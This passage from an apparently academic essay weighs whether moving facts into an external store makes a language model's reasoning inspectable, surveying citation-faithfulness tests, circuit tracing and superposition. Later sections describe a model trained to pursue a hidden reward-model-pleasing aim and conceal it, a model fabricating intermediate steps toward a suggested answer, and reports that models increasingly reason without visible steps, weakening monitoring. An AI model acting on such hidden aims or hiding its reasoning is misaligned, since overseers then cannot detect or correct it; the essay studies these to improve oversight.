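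As with LMLM, though, the scores don't measure residual facts precisely, because some of the correct answers may be guesses. PopQA's questions are about obscure people and works, and the core without lookups does almost as well on them as the ordinary network, which suggests that neither remembers much and both guess. On FactScore the core does better than the ordinary network. Its training was meant to discourage memorising facts, so it can hardly have memorised more of them, and the difference probably has more to do with how it writes. In *Search From the Start*, the QueryLM with 400 million parameters did better without search than with it on one test of linked facts (25.2% against 20.3%), which is hard to explain by memory alone.

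The test could also miss facts the core holds. In training, marked facts appeared right after a lookup had supplied them. Blocking lookups creates a condition that was rare in training, so the core may omit a fact that it would state if prompted differently.

Zhao and colleagues ran a more direct check on LMLM, using made-up author biographies whose details no network could have learned beforehand. They tracked the loss on the values that a lookup should return. This loss fell quickly under ordinary training, a sign that the network was memorising the values, but stayed high under LMLM training. Leaving a marked fact out of the loss therefore seems to keep the network from memorising it, and many residual facts probably enter by other routes.

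Some facts are deliberately kept out of the lookup record. The instructions for annotating Co-LMLM's training text exclude anything an educated adult would know without looking it up, such as that Paris is the capital of France. These facts stay in the ordinary text, and the core learns them as any other language model would. If someone asked which continent Halden Tools' customer is on, the record would probably end at Austria, and the core would add "Europe" itself. The gap is harmless here, but a chain of reasoning can depend on many such facts, and the lookup record will show none of them. What counts as common knowledge is also a matter of judgement. Gemini decided this for the first 60,000 documents, and two much smaller models decided it for the rest.

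Annotation errors are another way facts can enter the model's parameters. Feldman and colleagues had Claude Opus 5, an Anthropic model, check the annotations in passages from 25 Wikipedia articles, and found that the annotators had missed 19 of 723 facts. If that rate held across the training text behind the store of 2.2 billion entries, tens of millions of factual statements would have gone unmarked. About 2% of the annotations also leaked facts, usually because the question gave away something the document states only later. Feldman and colleagues write that these leaks put factual knowledge into the parameters.

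QueryLM's results suggest that residual facts may increase with network size. Without search, it answered 12.2% of TriviaQA questions correctly with 400 million parameters, 25.9% with 1.4 billion, and 31.3% with 3.3 billion. The larger networks also trained on more text, so size may not be the only cause. But the models in the window argument would be much larger than these and would presumably train on far more text. Unless the separation improves, their lookup records could be less complete than Co-LMLM's.

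Other methods may leave fewer residual facts. In *Knowledgeless Language Models*, Cohen, Lechtenbörger and Kerschke (2026) replaced the names of people, places and other entities in the training text with anonymous stand-ins. A network that never sees Napoleon's name beside his date of birth can't learn to connect the two, even if no annotator has recognised the date as a fact. Cohen and colleagues report that the networks recalled substantially less unaided, but were better than ordinary ones at answering from a text supplied to them. Anonymising names should have much less effect on facts that don't involve names, such as the boiling point of water, so even this core would hold knowledge that never appears in a lookup record.

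Co-LMLM thus meets none of the window argument's conditions in full. Its builders say that transparency depends on keeping the pathways for using knowledge legible, and Co-LMLM only partly does this, because the entries are legible but the queries and the decision whether to make one are not.

A lookup record shows which text from the store the core had available as it wrote each part of an answer. With written queries, it also shows what the core searched for. The record is more reliable than a model's own account of its reasoning, because the search program inserts the text and can log it independently of what the core writes. A reader can use it to trace a wrong date to a wrong entry, or to see that the core never consulted the store about the film's screenwriter. For obscure facts, the record is also good evidence that the core needed the store, since a core that answers 0.5% of SimpleQA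 questions alone and 21.7% with lookups can't have known many of those answers already.

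## Use: whether a retrieved fact produced the answer

A lookup record shows which entries the core received, but not whether they affected the answer. In the Halden Tools example, the core that had memorised the whole sequence received "Austria" from the store but would have written "Austria" whatever it received. Most research on this question concerns RAG systems that cite documents, because users rely on citations to learn where a statement came from.

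### Correct and faithful citations

Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, distinguished two properties of citations that earlier work had often conflated. A citation is correct if the cited document supports the statement, and faithful if the document also causally influenced the statement. Suppose a model is asked for the capital of Germany and receives a document that names Berlin. The model might read the answer in the document, or it might remember the answer and then look for a document that agrees with it, which Wallat and colleagues call post-rationalisation. In both cases, it will write "Berlin" and cite the document.

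A citation can be correct but unfaithful, meaning that the document supports the answer but the model didn't use it to produce that answer. This matters little to a reader who only wants to know whether Berlin is the capital of Germany, but it matters to someone who wants to know how the model reached its answer, or who corrects a document and expects the answer to change.

The two models write the same text, so an inspector has to change the input to tell them apart. Wallat and colleagues derive two predictions for a faithful citation. Changing the relevant information in the cited document should change the statement or make the model draw on other evidence. Adding irrelevant documents should not change the citation, as long as the answer stays the same. A citation that fails either test is suspect, but passing both doesn't prove it is faithful.

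### Planting words and changing facts

Wallat and colleagues tried the irrelevant-document test on Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained to answer from documents. The model answered real user questions, using five Wikipedia passages for each, and cited its sources. The researchers then took a cited statement, typically two to four tokens long, such as "Emperor penguin", and added it to the end of a passage that gave no evidence for it. They asked the question again. If the model repeated the statement, they checked whether it now cited the altered passage.

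The model cited the passage in 12% of cases when it was chosen at random, 55% when the model had already cited it for something else, and 57% when the model had judged it relevant but not cited it. Wallat and colleagues describe this as unfaithfulness in up to 57% of citations. That overstates what the test can show about ordinary use, because the experimenters set up the passages to provoke the fault. The model may also have taken "Emperor penguin" from a genuine source and then added a needless citation. The result does show that a few matching words are often enough for the model to cite a passage on the right subject.

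Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, ran the other test, which would also distinguish the two Halden Tools cores. They looked for a number, usually a date, that appeared in both the model's answer and the retrieved passages. They replaced it throughout the passages with a false one and asked again. They counted the claim as coming from the passages if the model gave the false number, and from memory if it repeated the original. When the passages dated the first iPhone to 1967, Qwen2.5-7B, a model with about 7 billion parameters, wrote that Apple released it on June 29, 1967. When the passages dated the start of the Seljuk Empire to 1866, the model still wrote that the empire began in 1037, and cited two of the passages.

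Across six models, between 1.2% and 15.7% of the claims came from memory. Within the Qwen2.5 family, the rate rose from 1.2% at 0.5 billion parameters to 13.3% at 14 billion. The four largest models attached citations to between 89% and 100% of their claims from memory, about as often as to their other claims, so a citation was almost no help in judging where a claim came from.

These figures are a better guide to ordinary behaviour than the 57%, but they depend heavily on how the dates were edited. For Qwen2.5-7B, the rate was 4.6% when Abbas and colleagues moved dates by two to five years, 8.2% for their default of 18 to 40 years, and 16.3% for 120 to 200 years. Rejecting an absurd date is arguably the right response. The researchers also found that their first version had left the true date visible in passage titles, such as "2016 Summer Olympics", which roughly doubled the measured rates.

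A deeper problem is that the edit makes the passage conflict with the model's memory, whereas in ordinary use the two mostly agree. If a model remembers that the iPhone came out in 2007 and also reads it, either source would be enough. The experiment shows which source the model follows when they disagree, but not which one produced the original answer. Both can also influence the same answer. In about a quarter of its answers, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model gave both the false date and the true one, and said the source looked wrong.

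Abbas and colleagues also tested whether an automatic checker could identify the claims the model made from memory by judging whether the cited passages supported them. It did no better than chance. They say this is because a model answering from memory picks a citation that agrees with what it wrote. This is a good argument about unedited text, but it doesn't fit their own experiment well, because the cited passages no longer contained the date the model gave. A competent checker should have noticed that, so much of the failure may be due to the checker.

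Comparing the model's probabilities for the disputed number with and without the passages worked better, but not well enough for practical use. When the experimenters used this comparison to flag suspicious claims, more than half the flags were wrong. The comparison mainly detects whether the model knew the fact, and a model can know a fact without relying on it. For 220 claims, Qwen2.5-7B could produce the date without any passages, but it followed the edited passages on 191 of them.

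### How one model decides to cite

In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, van Dort and Heuss (2026) looked for the components that make Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an 8-billion-parameter model from Meta, attach a citation. They used activation patching, which copies activations from one run of a network into another:

1. Give the model a question with a document that answers it, such as "Kampala is the capital of Uganda." After writing the answer, the model opens a citation.
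2. Ask the same question with an irrelevant document of matching structure and length. This time the model ends the sentence without a citation.
3. Repeat the irrelevant-document run, but overwrite the activations of one component with those it had in the relevant-document run.
4. Check whether the model now leans towards citing.

If it does, the component carries information that matters to the decision. Van Dort and Heuss also copied activations in the opposite direction, to find components that the model can't cite without. They measured the model's preference as a difference, d, between its raw scores for an opening bracket and for a full stop, and scored each patch by

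$$\text{Score} = \frac{d_{\text{patched}} - d_{\text{irrelevant}}}{d_{\text{relevant}} - d_{\text{irrelevant}}}$$

A score of 0 means that the patch changed nothing, and 1 means that it fully restored the preference for citing.

In these experiments, no single component controlled whether the model gave a citation. The process seems to begin in the first feed-forward layer, at the word "Uganda" in the document, and information then passes to "Uganda" in the question. The question has the same wording in both runs, but patching the activations at that one word could restore or break the citation. The model apparently marks the name as one that also occurs in the document. Many components in layers 10 to 20 then contribute, including attention heads, which carry information between positions in the text. Corrupting one head in layer 15 removed over 60% of the preference for citing, while restoring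 a single head typically recovered only 10% to 30%. The model apparently cites only when several conditions hold.

Van Dort and Heuss conclude that citing relies heavily on shallow cues such as matching names, and may run alongside the process that produces the answer instead of depending on it. They expected the activations at the answer word to be decisive if citations were faithful, but these were not among the strongest influences. This suggests some separation, but they didn't trace how the model produces the answer, so they can't say how far the two processes overlap. The irrelevant documents also stated the same kind of fact about a different entity, which made the name the main difference between documents and so favoured the conclusion about names. For a question about Uganda's capital, a document about Uganda that never mentions the capital would have been a harder test.

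Adjusting the components gave some control over citing. Multiplying the outputs of the relevant components by 1.2 restored more than 90% of missing citations with hardly any effect on the answers. Multiplying outputs by 0.6 removed 9 of 13 unwarranted citations. On HotpotQA, a test whose questions require several documents, amplification raised the share of answers that cited exactly the right documents from 0.1% to 2.4%, a large relative gain but still a very poor result. None of this makes the citations faithful, since a model that cites more readily may just attach more citations to answers it remembered.

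### Why attention weights are not enough

Using attention weights to judge whether the model used a retrieved passage would take less work. Information can get from a document to the answer only through the attention layers, so a heavily weighted passage looks like one the model used.

In 2019, researchers argued about whether attention weights explain a model's predictions, mostly using small recurrent networks that classify text. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Sarthak Jain and Byron Wallace showed that attention weights often disagreed with other measures of a word's importance, and that very different weights could yield almost the same prediction. Sarah Wiegreffe and Yuval Pinter replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* that Jain and Wallace had altered the weights separately for each input, without training a network that would produce them. In the stricter tests they proposed,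 the learned weights did carry useful information, and they argued that whether attention is an explanation depends on what one expects of an explanation. Researchers now generally treat attention weights as a clue to where information may have come from, and look to interventions for evidence that the network used it.

In *ReDeEP*, Sun, Zang and colleagues (2024) tried to measure separately how much a RAG model draws on the supplied documents and on its own parameters. Their context score takes the document tokens that an attention head attends to most and measures how close they are in meaning to the token the model is writing. Their parametric score measures how much a feed-forward layer changes the model's prediction of the next token.

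In Llama 2 7B, answers that contradicted or went beyond the documents had lower context scores than truthful answers in 1,006 of 1,024 attention heads, and higher parametric scores in the later layers. Sun and colleagues found that the model more often lost the right information after the heads had attended to it than failed to attend to it. In those cases, someone reading the attention weights would see that the heads had attended to the right passage and wrongly conclude that the model had used it.

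Yeh, Li and Mallick (2025), in *LUMINA*, object that Sun and colleagues had shown only that their scores predict errors, not that they measure use. Their own method replaces the documents with random ones and measures how far the model's predictions shift. They then tested whether this measure behaved as expected, for example whether it was higher when a model summarised a text than when it answered a question. It passed in all four models they tested. These checks compare averages over more than 65,000 tokens, however, so the measure could still be wrong about a particular answer.

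Studies also disagree about what strong parametric activity means. In *FACTUM*, Dassen, Kotula and colleagues (2026) found that correct citations came with larger contributions from the feed-forward layers, whereas Sun and colleagues had associated such activity with errors. Dassen and colleagues suggest that the model may be confirming the document against its own knowledge. The findings are compatible, because *FACTUM* counts a citation as correct if the document supports the statement, which can be true even when the model remembered the statement. The size of a feed-forward layer's contribution is also a rough measure of recall, since these layers do more than store facts. The pattern that marked a correct citation differed between the 3-billion and 8-billion-parameter models in the study, so a measure calibrated on one model may not work on another.

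### Cores with less to fall back on

Defenders of external stores can reply that all these models hold their own copy of many facts. A core that never learned when the Seljuk Empire began can't answer 1037 from memory when the store returns 1866. More generally, a core can't answer from memory and cite the store afterwards if it never learned the fact.

Abbas and colleagues provide the best evidence for this. When the passages disagreed, Qwen2.5-7B answered from memory on 13.2% of the claims whose dates it could produce without any passages, compared with 2.9% of the claims whose dates it couldn't. So most of the failures involved facts the model already had.

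Training may also affect whether a model uses the facts it retrieves. *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2025) cites an earlier finding by Goyal and colleagues that fine-tuning a model on questions it can already answer makes it rely more on memory and less on the supplied text. LMLM's training should have the opposite effect, because Zhao and colleagues reward the core for copying values that the database has just returned. Only one of Co-LMLM's 45 errors involved a misused entry, which is consistent with this expectation.

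Co-LMLM also avoids the problem that van Dort and Heuss describe. Feldman and colleagues link every entry in the store to its source document, so the program can supply the citation and the core doesn't have to choose one by matching names. The citation correctly identifies where the entry came from, but it could still be unfaithful if the core would have written the same thing without the entry.

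That remains possible for residual facts, because both the store and the core can supply the answer. The evidence from Abbas and colleagues is also indirect. They compared known and unknown facts within ordinary models, and known facts differ from unknown ones in other ways, such as how obviously false an edited date looks. Running their test on LMLM and on an ordinary network of the same size would be more informative.

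A second copy of a fact may also help. Tang, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Parametric Knowledge Injection in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, tested three models on news from 2025, which was too recent to be in their training text. Without the articles, the models answered 6% to 14% of single-fact questions correctly. With the right passages in the prompt, they answered 70% to 74%. When the experimenters also trained the content of each passage into a small set of added parameters, the scores rose to between 76% and 80%. Some of this gain may come from question-answering practice in the extra training, but it is at least evidence that memory can help a model use a text as well as compete with it.

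The same experiment suggests that removing a model's stored knowledge doesn't ensure that it will use a text properly. These models had little or no stored knowledge of the events and received the right passages, but still got more than a quarter of the single-fact questions wrong. Another model wrote the questions and marked the answers, so some of the errors may not be genuine. *MemTrace* (2026) similarly reports that all the systems it covers, which give language models a long-term memory, made errors even after retrieving the relevant records.

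The reply is therefore strongest for single facts that have been shown to be missing from the core. Copying such a fact is also the easiest way to use it. On questions that required several facts from the same news article, the models Tang and colleagues tested scored 57% to 66% when given the passages, lower than their scores on single facts. In the Halden Tools example, the core has to identify Brandt Optics as the customer, rather than give it as the answer, and then look up where the customer is based. A core that stores nothing about either company could still go wrong at that step.

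## Combination and action: what the core does with the facts it has read

To answer many questions, a model must do more than copy a fact. To name the capital of the state containing Dallas, it has to identify the state as Texas and then find the capital of Texas. Texas appears in neither the question nor the answer, "Austin". If an ordinary model identifies Texas along the way, it does so in its activations, and several groups have looked for evidence of this there.

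### From Dallas to Austin in an ordinary model

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. They gave it the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it continued with "Austin". It might have worked this out in two steps or memorised the completion from a similar sentence in its training text.

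Most neurons in a language model respond to several unrelated things, which makes them hard to interpret. A likely reason is superposition: the network represents more features than it has neurons, so the features overlap. A feature is a property of the input or of the planned output, for example that the text concerns Texas or that the next word should be a capital city. To separate the features, Lindsey and colleagues used a method called circuit tracing:

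1. Train a second network to imitate the model's feed-forward layers. This one had 30 million features, of which only a few are active at a time.
2. Run the question and calculate how strongly each active feature contributes to other features and to the answer. Keep only the most important connections. The result is an attribution graph.
3. Label each feature by looking at the texts that activate it, and group features with similar roles by hand.
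4. Go back to the original model, suppress or add a group of features, and check whether the answer changes as the graph predicts.

In the graph for the Dallas question, features for Dallas activated features for Texas. The Texas features, together with features that promote the name of a capital, raised the probability of "Austin". When the experimenters suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features that promote a capital, the model gave words that weren't capitals.

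They also asked the same question about Oakland, recorded which features stood for California, and put them in place of the Texas features in the Dallas question. The model then answered "Sacramento". That answer is hard to explain if the model was only reciting a sentence about Dallas.

However, the graph also contained connections from Dallas to Austin that bypassed Texas, so the model was reasoning in two steps and using a shortcut at the same time. The two Halden Tools cores, one chaining facts and the other reciting, are extremes. A real core could do some of both in a single answer.

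Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found a similar circuit in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct without training a second network. The researchers, from the AI research organisation Transluce and Stanford University, worked with the model's own neurons. They estimated the contribution of a neuron v to the answer as

$$\text{contribution}(v) = v(x) \cdot \frac{\partial m}{\partial v(x)}$$

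Here v(x) is the neuron's activation on the question x, and m is the sum of the raw scores for the five most likely next tokens. The second factor measures how much m would change if the activation changed slightly. To calculate it, they replaced the model's non-linear operations with linear approximations. They kept every neuron that contributed at least 0.5% of m.

For the Dallas question, this left 257 of the roughly 459,000 neurons in the model's feed-forward layers. Arora and colleagues picked out 23 with especially meaningful descriptions, and these fell into the same six groups that Lindsey and colleagues had found in a different model. The Texas group had only two neurons, and suppressing them led the model to name the capitals of other states. Across 50 such questions, adjusting just one neuron in layer 23 usually made the model give the state instead of its capital, which suggests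 the neuron belongs to the second step.

*MicroLens* (2026) provides evidence about the order of the steps. It decodes the activations in each layer of Gemma-3-4B-it, a small Google model, into words. At the word "Dallas", "Texas" appeared from layer 6. At the end of the question, "Texas" appeared in layer 23 and "Austin" only in layer 26. Here too, replacing "Texas" with "California" changed the answer to "Sacramento".

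Evidence from three models and three methods thus points to the same intermediate step. For combining facts, this supports the objection's premise that the reasoning happens in parameters and activations that a store doesn't display. It also shows that researchers can sometimes trace that reasoning anyway.

Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their published examples are the successes, and even those capture only a small part of what the model did. The later studies reused a question that was already known to work, so they don't show how often the method succeeds.

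Lindsey and colleagues report that when the method works, a trained person can often spot the key mechanisms in under ten minutes and understand the overall picture within one or two hours, though checking it can take longer. But a graph like the one for Dallas explains the choice of a single token, and a long answer contains hundreds.

Arora and colleagues likewise concede that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. Their follow-up, *ADAG* (2026), groups and labels the neurons automatically. For the Dallas question it produced at least 45 groups, many of which were labelled with other states and hardly affected the answer. When the experimenters adjusted a group labelled as western state capitals, the probability of "Austin" was still 96.5%. Adjusting the group labelled "Dallas Texas" lowered it to 52.7%. Automatic labels therefore save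 work, but someone still has to test which groups affect the answer.

### When both facts come from the store

Suppose a core has neither fact and must look up both. It sends the query (Dallas, State), receives "Texas", sends (Texas, Capital) and receives "Austin". One line of the lookup record now shows the intermediate step that Lindsey and colleagues needed 30 million features and a series of experiments to establish. An inspector can therefore find out much more easily whether the model went by way of Texas, but still has to check that the core used what it read.

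The record is also harder to fit to a predetermined answer than written reasoning is. In one of Lindsey and colleagues' examples, someone suggested an answer to Claude 3.5 Haiku, and the model worked backwards from it, inventing an intermediate value that would produce that answer. A core can't invent the value that the store returns, although it could still choose queries to support an answer it had already reached.

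Looking facts up might even make two-step questions easier. Lindsey and colleagues cite earlier evidence that ordinary models sometimes fail such questions because they complete the first step too late. By the time the network reaches "Texas", the remaining layers may lack what they need to find the capital, even if earlier layers have it. A lookup puts "Texas" in the text, so the core can use all its layers for the second step.

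So far this is mostly a possibility. Zhao and colleagues say multi-step questions are outside LMLM's current scope, and Co-LMLM's low scores on linked facts suggest it doesn't chain lookups well. Both facts about Texas might also count as common knowledge, which Co-LMLM's core supplies without a lookup.

Even a complete record of the core's lookups doesn't contain the rule it used to combine the facts. If the question is how old Napoleon was when he died, the store returns two dates, August 15, 1769 and May 5, 1821. The answer is 51, because he died before his birthday that year. A core that only subtracted the years would answer 52. For someone born in March who died in December, both methods would give the right answer, and the record wouldn't show which one the core had used.

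The core may use neither of these methods. Lindsey and colleagues describe separate circuits for addition in Claude 3.5 Haiku, one for the last digit of the sum and another for its approximate size. Few people would guess this from reading questions and answers. The researchers found several mechanisms running in parallel for almost every prompt they investigated.

LMLM's triplets can't hold the rules. A store of whole passages, like the one QueryLM searches, could include a rule, such as a sentence explaining how to calculate an age, but the core would still have to apply it to the two dates.

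Lewis Carroll described this problem in his 1895 dialogue *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*. The Tortoise accepts the premises of an argument but not its conclusion. Achilles adds the premise that if the others are true, the conclusion must be true. The Tortoise accepts this too but still won't draw the conclusion, so Achilles has to add another premise, and so on without end. Something outside the store likewise has to apply its rules, however many it contains.

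The part that combines the facts could be simpler than a neural network, as it was in MYCIN. Zhao and colleagues mention symbolic reasoning, in which a program applies explicit rules, among the techniques that might one day be combined with LMLMs. Such a system would make more of the combining readable, as NEOMYCIN did, but it would also leave the neural core with less to do.

Inspecting a neural core requires something like circuit tracing, but current methods only partly explain how a network uses attention. Lindsey and colleagues treat the original model's attention patterns as fixed, so their graphs can show that information moved from one word to another, but not why the network attended to the word it came from. A core with a store gets its facts from entries already in the text, so much of its reasoning may consist of attending to the right entry at the right moment, which these graphs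 don't explain.

Current models can also do increasingly more of this combining without writing anything down. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute warns that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. The Chinese outlet 凤凰网科技 reports in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026) that, in the Institute's tests, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve mathematics problems that would take a strong student an estimated 40 minutes without writing out any steps, compared with about 6 minutes for earlier models. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) link this ability to better text prediction in pre-training and to some changes in architecture.

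A lookup record would be little help in understanding how a core solves competition mathematics problems. These problems require hardly any facts about particular people, places or works, so the core could solve one with few lookups or none.

### What stays in the core

Because LMLM keeps common knowledge in its parameters, an operator can only partly control its answers by choosing what the store contains. In Zhao and colleagues' example of a restaurant chain's customer service agent, removing every entry on prescription medicine would keep the agent from looking up a particular dose. But the core might still have learned that mixing sleeping pills and alcohol is dangerous, and might advise a customer accordingly.

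Skills also stay in the core. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the first line of a couplet, ending in "grab it". Before the model began the second line, features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active, and it then wrote a line ending in "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed the plan to use "rabbit", the model wrote a different line that led naturally to "habit". They found planned words like these in about half of the poems they examined. A store might list rhyming words, but it would not contain the skill of choosing the last word first and building the line towards it.

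A model can also use rules of thumb. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, features that represent being unable to answer are active by default, and features for familiar names switch them off. This often works, because a model usually has more facts about names that occur often in its training text. It failed when someone asked for a paper by a particular researcher. The name was familiar, so the model gave a title, but it was wrong. A core with a store could learn a similar rule for when to look something up, and would then skip the lookup for familiar names even when it lacked the fact it needed.

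The last item is what the core tends to bring about, which we can call its goals if the tendency is consistent enough. LMLM's training recipe moves only facts to the external store, so it doesn't address these tendencies. Later training to make the model a useful assistant would also act on the core.

### Two advisers with the same library

In a thought experiment, two financial advisers share a library that lists every investment fund's annual fee, past returns and sales commission. One adviser wants clients to do well, and the other wants to earn commission. When a client asks both of them where to put some savings, they read the pages on the same three funds. The first recommends the fund with the lowest fee, and the second recommends the one with the highest commission.

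The weak claim also applies to action. Nobody could tell the advisers apart by reading the library, however accurate and complete it was, because its contents would be the same if both advisers were honest or if neither were.

A record of which pages each adviser read might reveal more, because people with different aims need different facts. If the second adviser always checked the commissions and the first never did, that would strongly suggest their aims differed. But a conscientious adviser might check the commissions to disclose them to clients, and a greedy one might know them by heart. Residual facts in a language model are like the commissions the greedy adviser has memorized.

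The reading record can also rule out ignorance as the explanation for bad advice. If the second adviser had read and understood that the recommended fund charges the highest fee, the bad advice came from poor judgement or a bad aim. One recommendation wouldn't show which. Over a hundred clients, though, poor judgement should produce mistakes that don't consistently favour anyone, while a desire for commission should produce mistakes that earn the adviser money. An external store could make tests of a model's behaviour more informative in the same way, by showing which facts the core had read each time.

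### A model with a hidden aim

Lindsey and colleagues examined a model that Marks and colleagues had trained to have a hidden aim. The aim concerned reward models, which are networks that score a language model's answers during training so that it learns to produce higher-scoring ones. The training text included fictional material that described a study at Oxford that had supposedly found odd preferences in reward models, such as favouring recipes with chocolate and poems that end with a verse about the poem itself.

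Marks and colleagues then trained the model to act on some of these preferences but not on others. They also penalised it for mentioning the preferences, so it did not mention them when asked. The model also began to act more on the preferences it had not been trained on, such as the one for verses about the poem. It had apparently learned a general strategy of satisfying reward models' preferences, and taken the details of those preferences from what it had read.

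Lindsey and colleagues found a feature for the preferences described in the fictional study. It was active in all 100 short dialogues they tried, whatever the topic. When the same sentences appeared without the dialogue format, it was active in only one, a request for a poem. Suppressing this and related features lowered the probability of a verse about the poem itself from about 48% to 12%. In another test, the model listed some law schools and then added an irrelevant reminder, either to call the emergency services on witnessing a crime (42% of samples) or to vote (56%). Suppressing the features lowered these figures to 6% and 0%.

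A readable store would not have contained this aim, but it might have contained the beliefs the aim depended on, since the model could hardly satisfy a preference it hadn't been trained on without information about that preference. An inspector who found entries about reward models scoring recipes higher when they include chocolate would have good reason to ask why an assistant needed them. It would be even more suspicious if the model looked up reward models while answering a question about soup. Readable contents can therefore provide evidence about aims, even though they don't explain how the core acts on them.

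The chocolate example also shows how this evidence can disappear. When asked for the best ingredient to put in a soup, the model answered "Chocolate", one of the preferences it had been trained on. The strongest pathways to that answer ran from ordinary cooking features and bypassed the features for reward models. The reward-model features still had some influence, since suppressing them changed the answer to "vegetables". But training had evidently turned part of the strategy into a habit that no longer depended on the belief. A core with such a habit could recommend chocolate without any lookup, and deleting the entry about chocolate might not stop it.

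The fictional study was conspicuous because it had no other use, but many aims would depend on beliefs that look innocent. The adviser who wants commission, for example, needs only the commission figures, which belong in the library anyway.

Tracing the aim inside the network avoids these problems but has others. Lindsey and colleagues already knew the aim, and they had trained their feature-finding network on text that included the fictional material. Someone inspecting an unfamiliar model would have neither advantage. Lindsey and colleagues also warn that their method could easily miss dangerous reasoning, so finding none would be only modest evidence that a model is safe.

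## Whether a core with fewer facts is easier to analyse

The main reply to the strong claim is that there is less to explain in a network that holds fewer facts, and that what remains is the part researchers have methods for analysing. If that is right, Premise 4, which says that moving the facts leaves the core's way of computing unchanged, would be false, and the change would help the builders.

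### How much room the facts take

In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) trained networks on invented biographies to measure how much a network can store. They generated the facts at random, so they could calculate how many bits of information the facts contained. A birth date drawn from 67,200 possible dates carries about 16 bits, and a birth city drawn from 200 carries just under 8. With enough training, networks of many sizes reached a limit of about 2 bits per parameter.

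This figure allows a rough estimate for LMLM's database of 54.6 million entries. If each entry takes 20 bits to specify, an ordinary network would need

$$\frac{54.6\ \text{million entries} \times 20\ \text{bits}}{2\ \text{bits per parameter}} \approx 550\ \text{million parameters}$$

to hold them all. The 20 bits are an assumption, a little more than one of those birth dates, and the true average could easily be half or double that. LMLM's largest core has 382 million parameters, so on this estimate the database holds more than the core could memorise even if it did nothing else.

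The figure of 2 bits per parameter is also uncertain. Allen-Zhu and Li's networks reached that rate only when the training text stated each fact about 1,000 times. When it stated each fact 100 times, the rate fell to 1 bit, which would double the estimate to 1.1 billion parameters. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites a later figure from Morris and colleagues of about 3.6 bits, which would lower the estimate to about 300 million.

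But an ordinary network of LMLM's size doesn't hold all these facts. Zhao and colleagues trained their networks on eight passes through Wikipedia, which presumably states most obscure facts only once or twice. Irrelevant text also reduces how much a network stores. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed one part of useful text with seven parts of junk, networks that saw each useful fact 100 times stored about a twentieth as much useful knowledge as without the junk. Moving the facts out of such a small network therefore frees far fewer than 550 million parameters. A network with 100 billion parameters could hold the whole database, but the database would take up only about half of one per cent of them.

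The facts take up a large share of the parameters, and Allen-Zhu and Li's results suggest that they don't sit in one place that an analyst could ignore. Their networks remembered about 2 bits per parameter, and storing each parameter in 8 bits did not reduce this. The facts therefore use at least a quarter of the theoretical maximum, and Allen-Zhu and Li infer that networks must pack them very compactly across all layers. Even networks without any feed-forward layers came close to 2 bits per parameter.

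### Features that overlap

Facts could also get in an analyst's way through superposition. Let d<sub>i</sub> be the direction among the activations that represents feature i, scaled to length 1, and let a<sub>i</sub> be how strongly that feature is present. The activations at one position are then roughly

$$x = \sum_i a_i d_i$$

To find out how strongly feature j is present, an analyst or a later layer can take the dot product of x with d<sub>j</sub>:

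$$d_j \cdot x = a_j + \sum_{i \neq j} a_i \, (d_j \cdot d_i)$$

The second term is interference from other features. It would be zero if all the directions were at right angles to each other, but a space with 1,000 dimensions has room for only 1,000 such directions. *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models* (2026) describes the interference as the downside of encoding more features than the model has dimensions. The interference is usually tolerable because few features are active at once and the inactive ones add nothing to the sum.

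If many features stand for particular people, companies and films, a core that no longer stores facts about them may need fewer features, and the rest could overlap less. But the overlap also depends on the number of dimensions. A network with 10,000 features in 1,000 dimensions, for example, has 10 features per dimension. Removing 8,000 features that serve only stored facts lowers the ratio to 2. If the builders then decide that the network is larger than it needs to be and shrink it to 200 dimensions, the ratio returns to 10.

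A mathematical result called the Welch bound gives the smallest overlap that n features can have in m dimensions, however well training arranges them. The root-mean-square of the dot products between different features is at least

$$\sqrt{\frac{n-m}{m(n-1)}}$$

| Features | Dimensions | Ratio | Smallest possible overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 10 | 0.030 |
| 2,000 | 1,000 | 2 | 0.022 |
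| 2,000 | 200 | 10 | 0.067 |

Removing four-fifths of the features lowers this minimum overlap by only a quarter. In practice the benefit could be even smaller, because a feature for Napoleon causes no interference while the model is writing about soup. The analyst gains more from having only 2,000 features to identify instead of 10,000. Shrinking the network keeps the number of features at 2,000 but more than doubles the overlap compared with the original network. Whether the small core is easier to analyse would then depend on whether the number of features or the overlap between them was the greater obstacle.

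The assumption that 8,000 features would be removed is also optimistic. The storage estimate is for facts held in parameters, but superposition occurs in activations, and removing a fact from the parameters need not remove the matching feature from the activations. When the store returns "Brandt Optics", the core still has to represent that name well enough to write the next query. A general-purpose feature for "the name just returned" may be enough, or the core may learn features for particular companies anyway, since their names still appear throughout its training text.

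Networks can also compute in superposition, and this affects reasoning directly. Suppose a network has 100 yes-or-no features, of which only two or three are ever on together, and has to detect which pairs are on together. There are 4,950 pairs. If the network had one neuron for each pair, an analyst could read each answer from a single neuron. But the network could instead use about 500 neurons, each of which adds up a random 20 of the features, subtracts one, and turns a negative result into zero. Such a neuron is active when any two of its 20 features are on. To check a particular pair, a later layer averages the roughly 20 neurons that include both features. The average is high when both are on and usually much lower otherwise.

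None of these 500 neurons has a simple meaning of its own. The example doesn't depend on stored facts, because the features could be parts of speech or steps in a proof. This kind of superposition would remain even if the model stored no facts about the world.

### Lookup as the part that resists explanation

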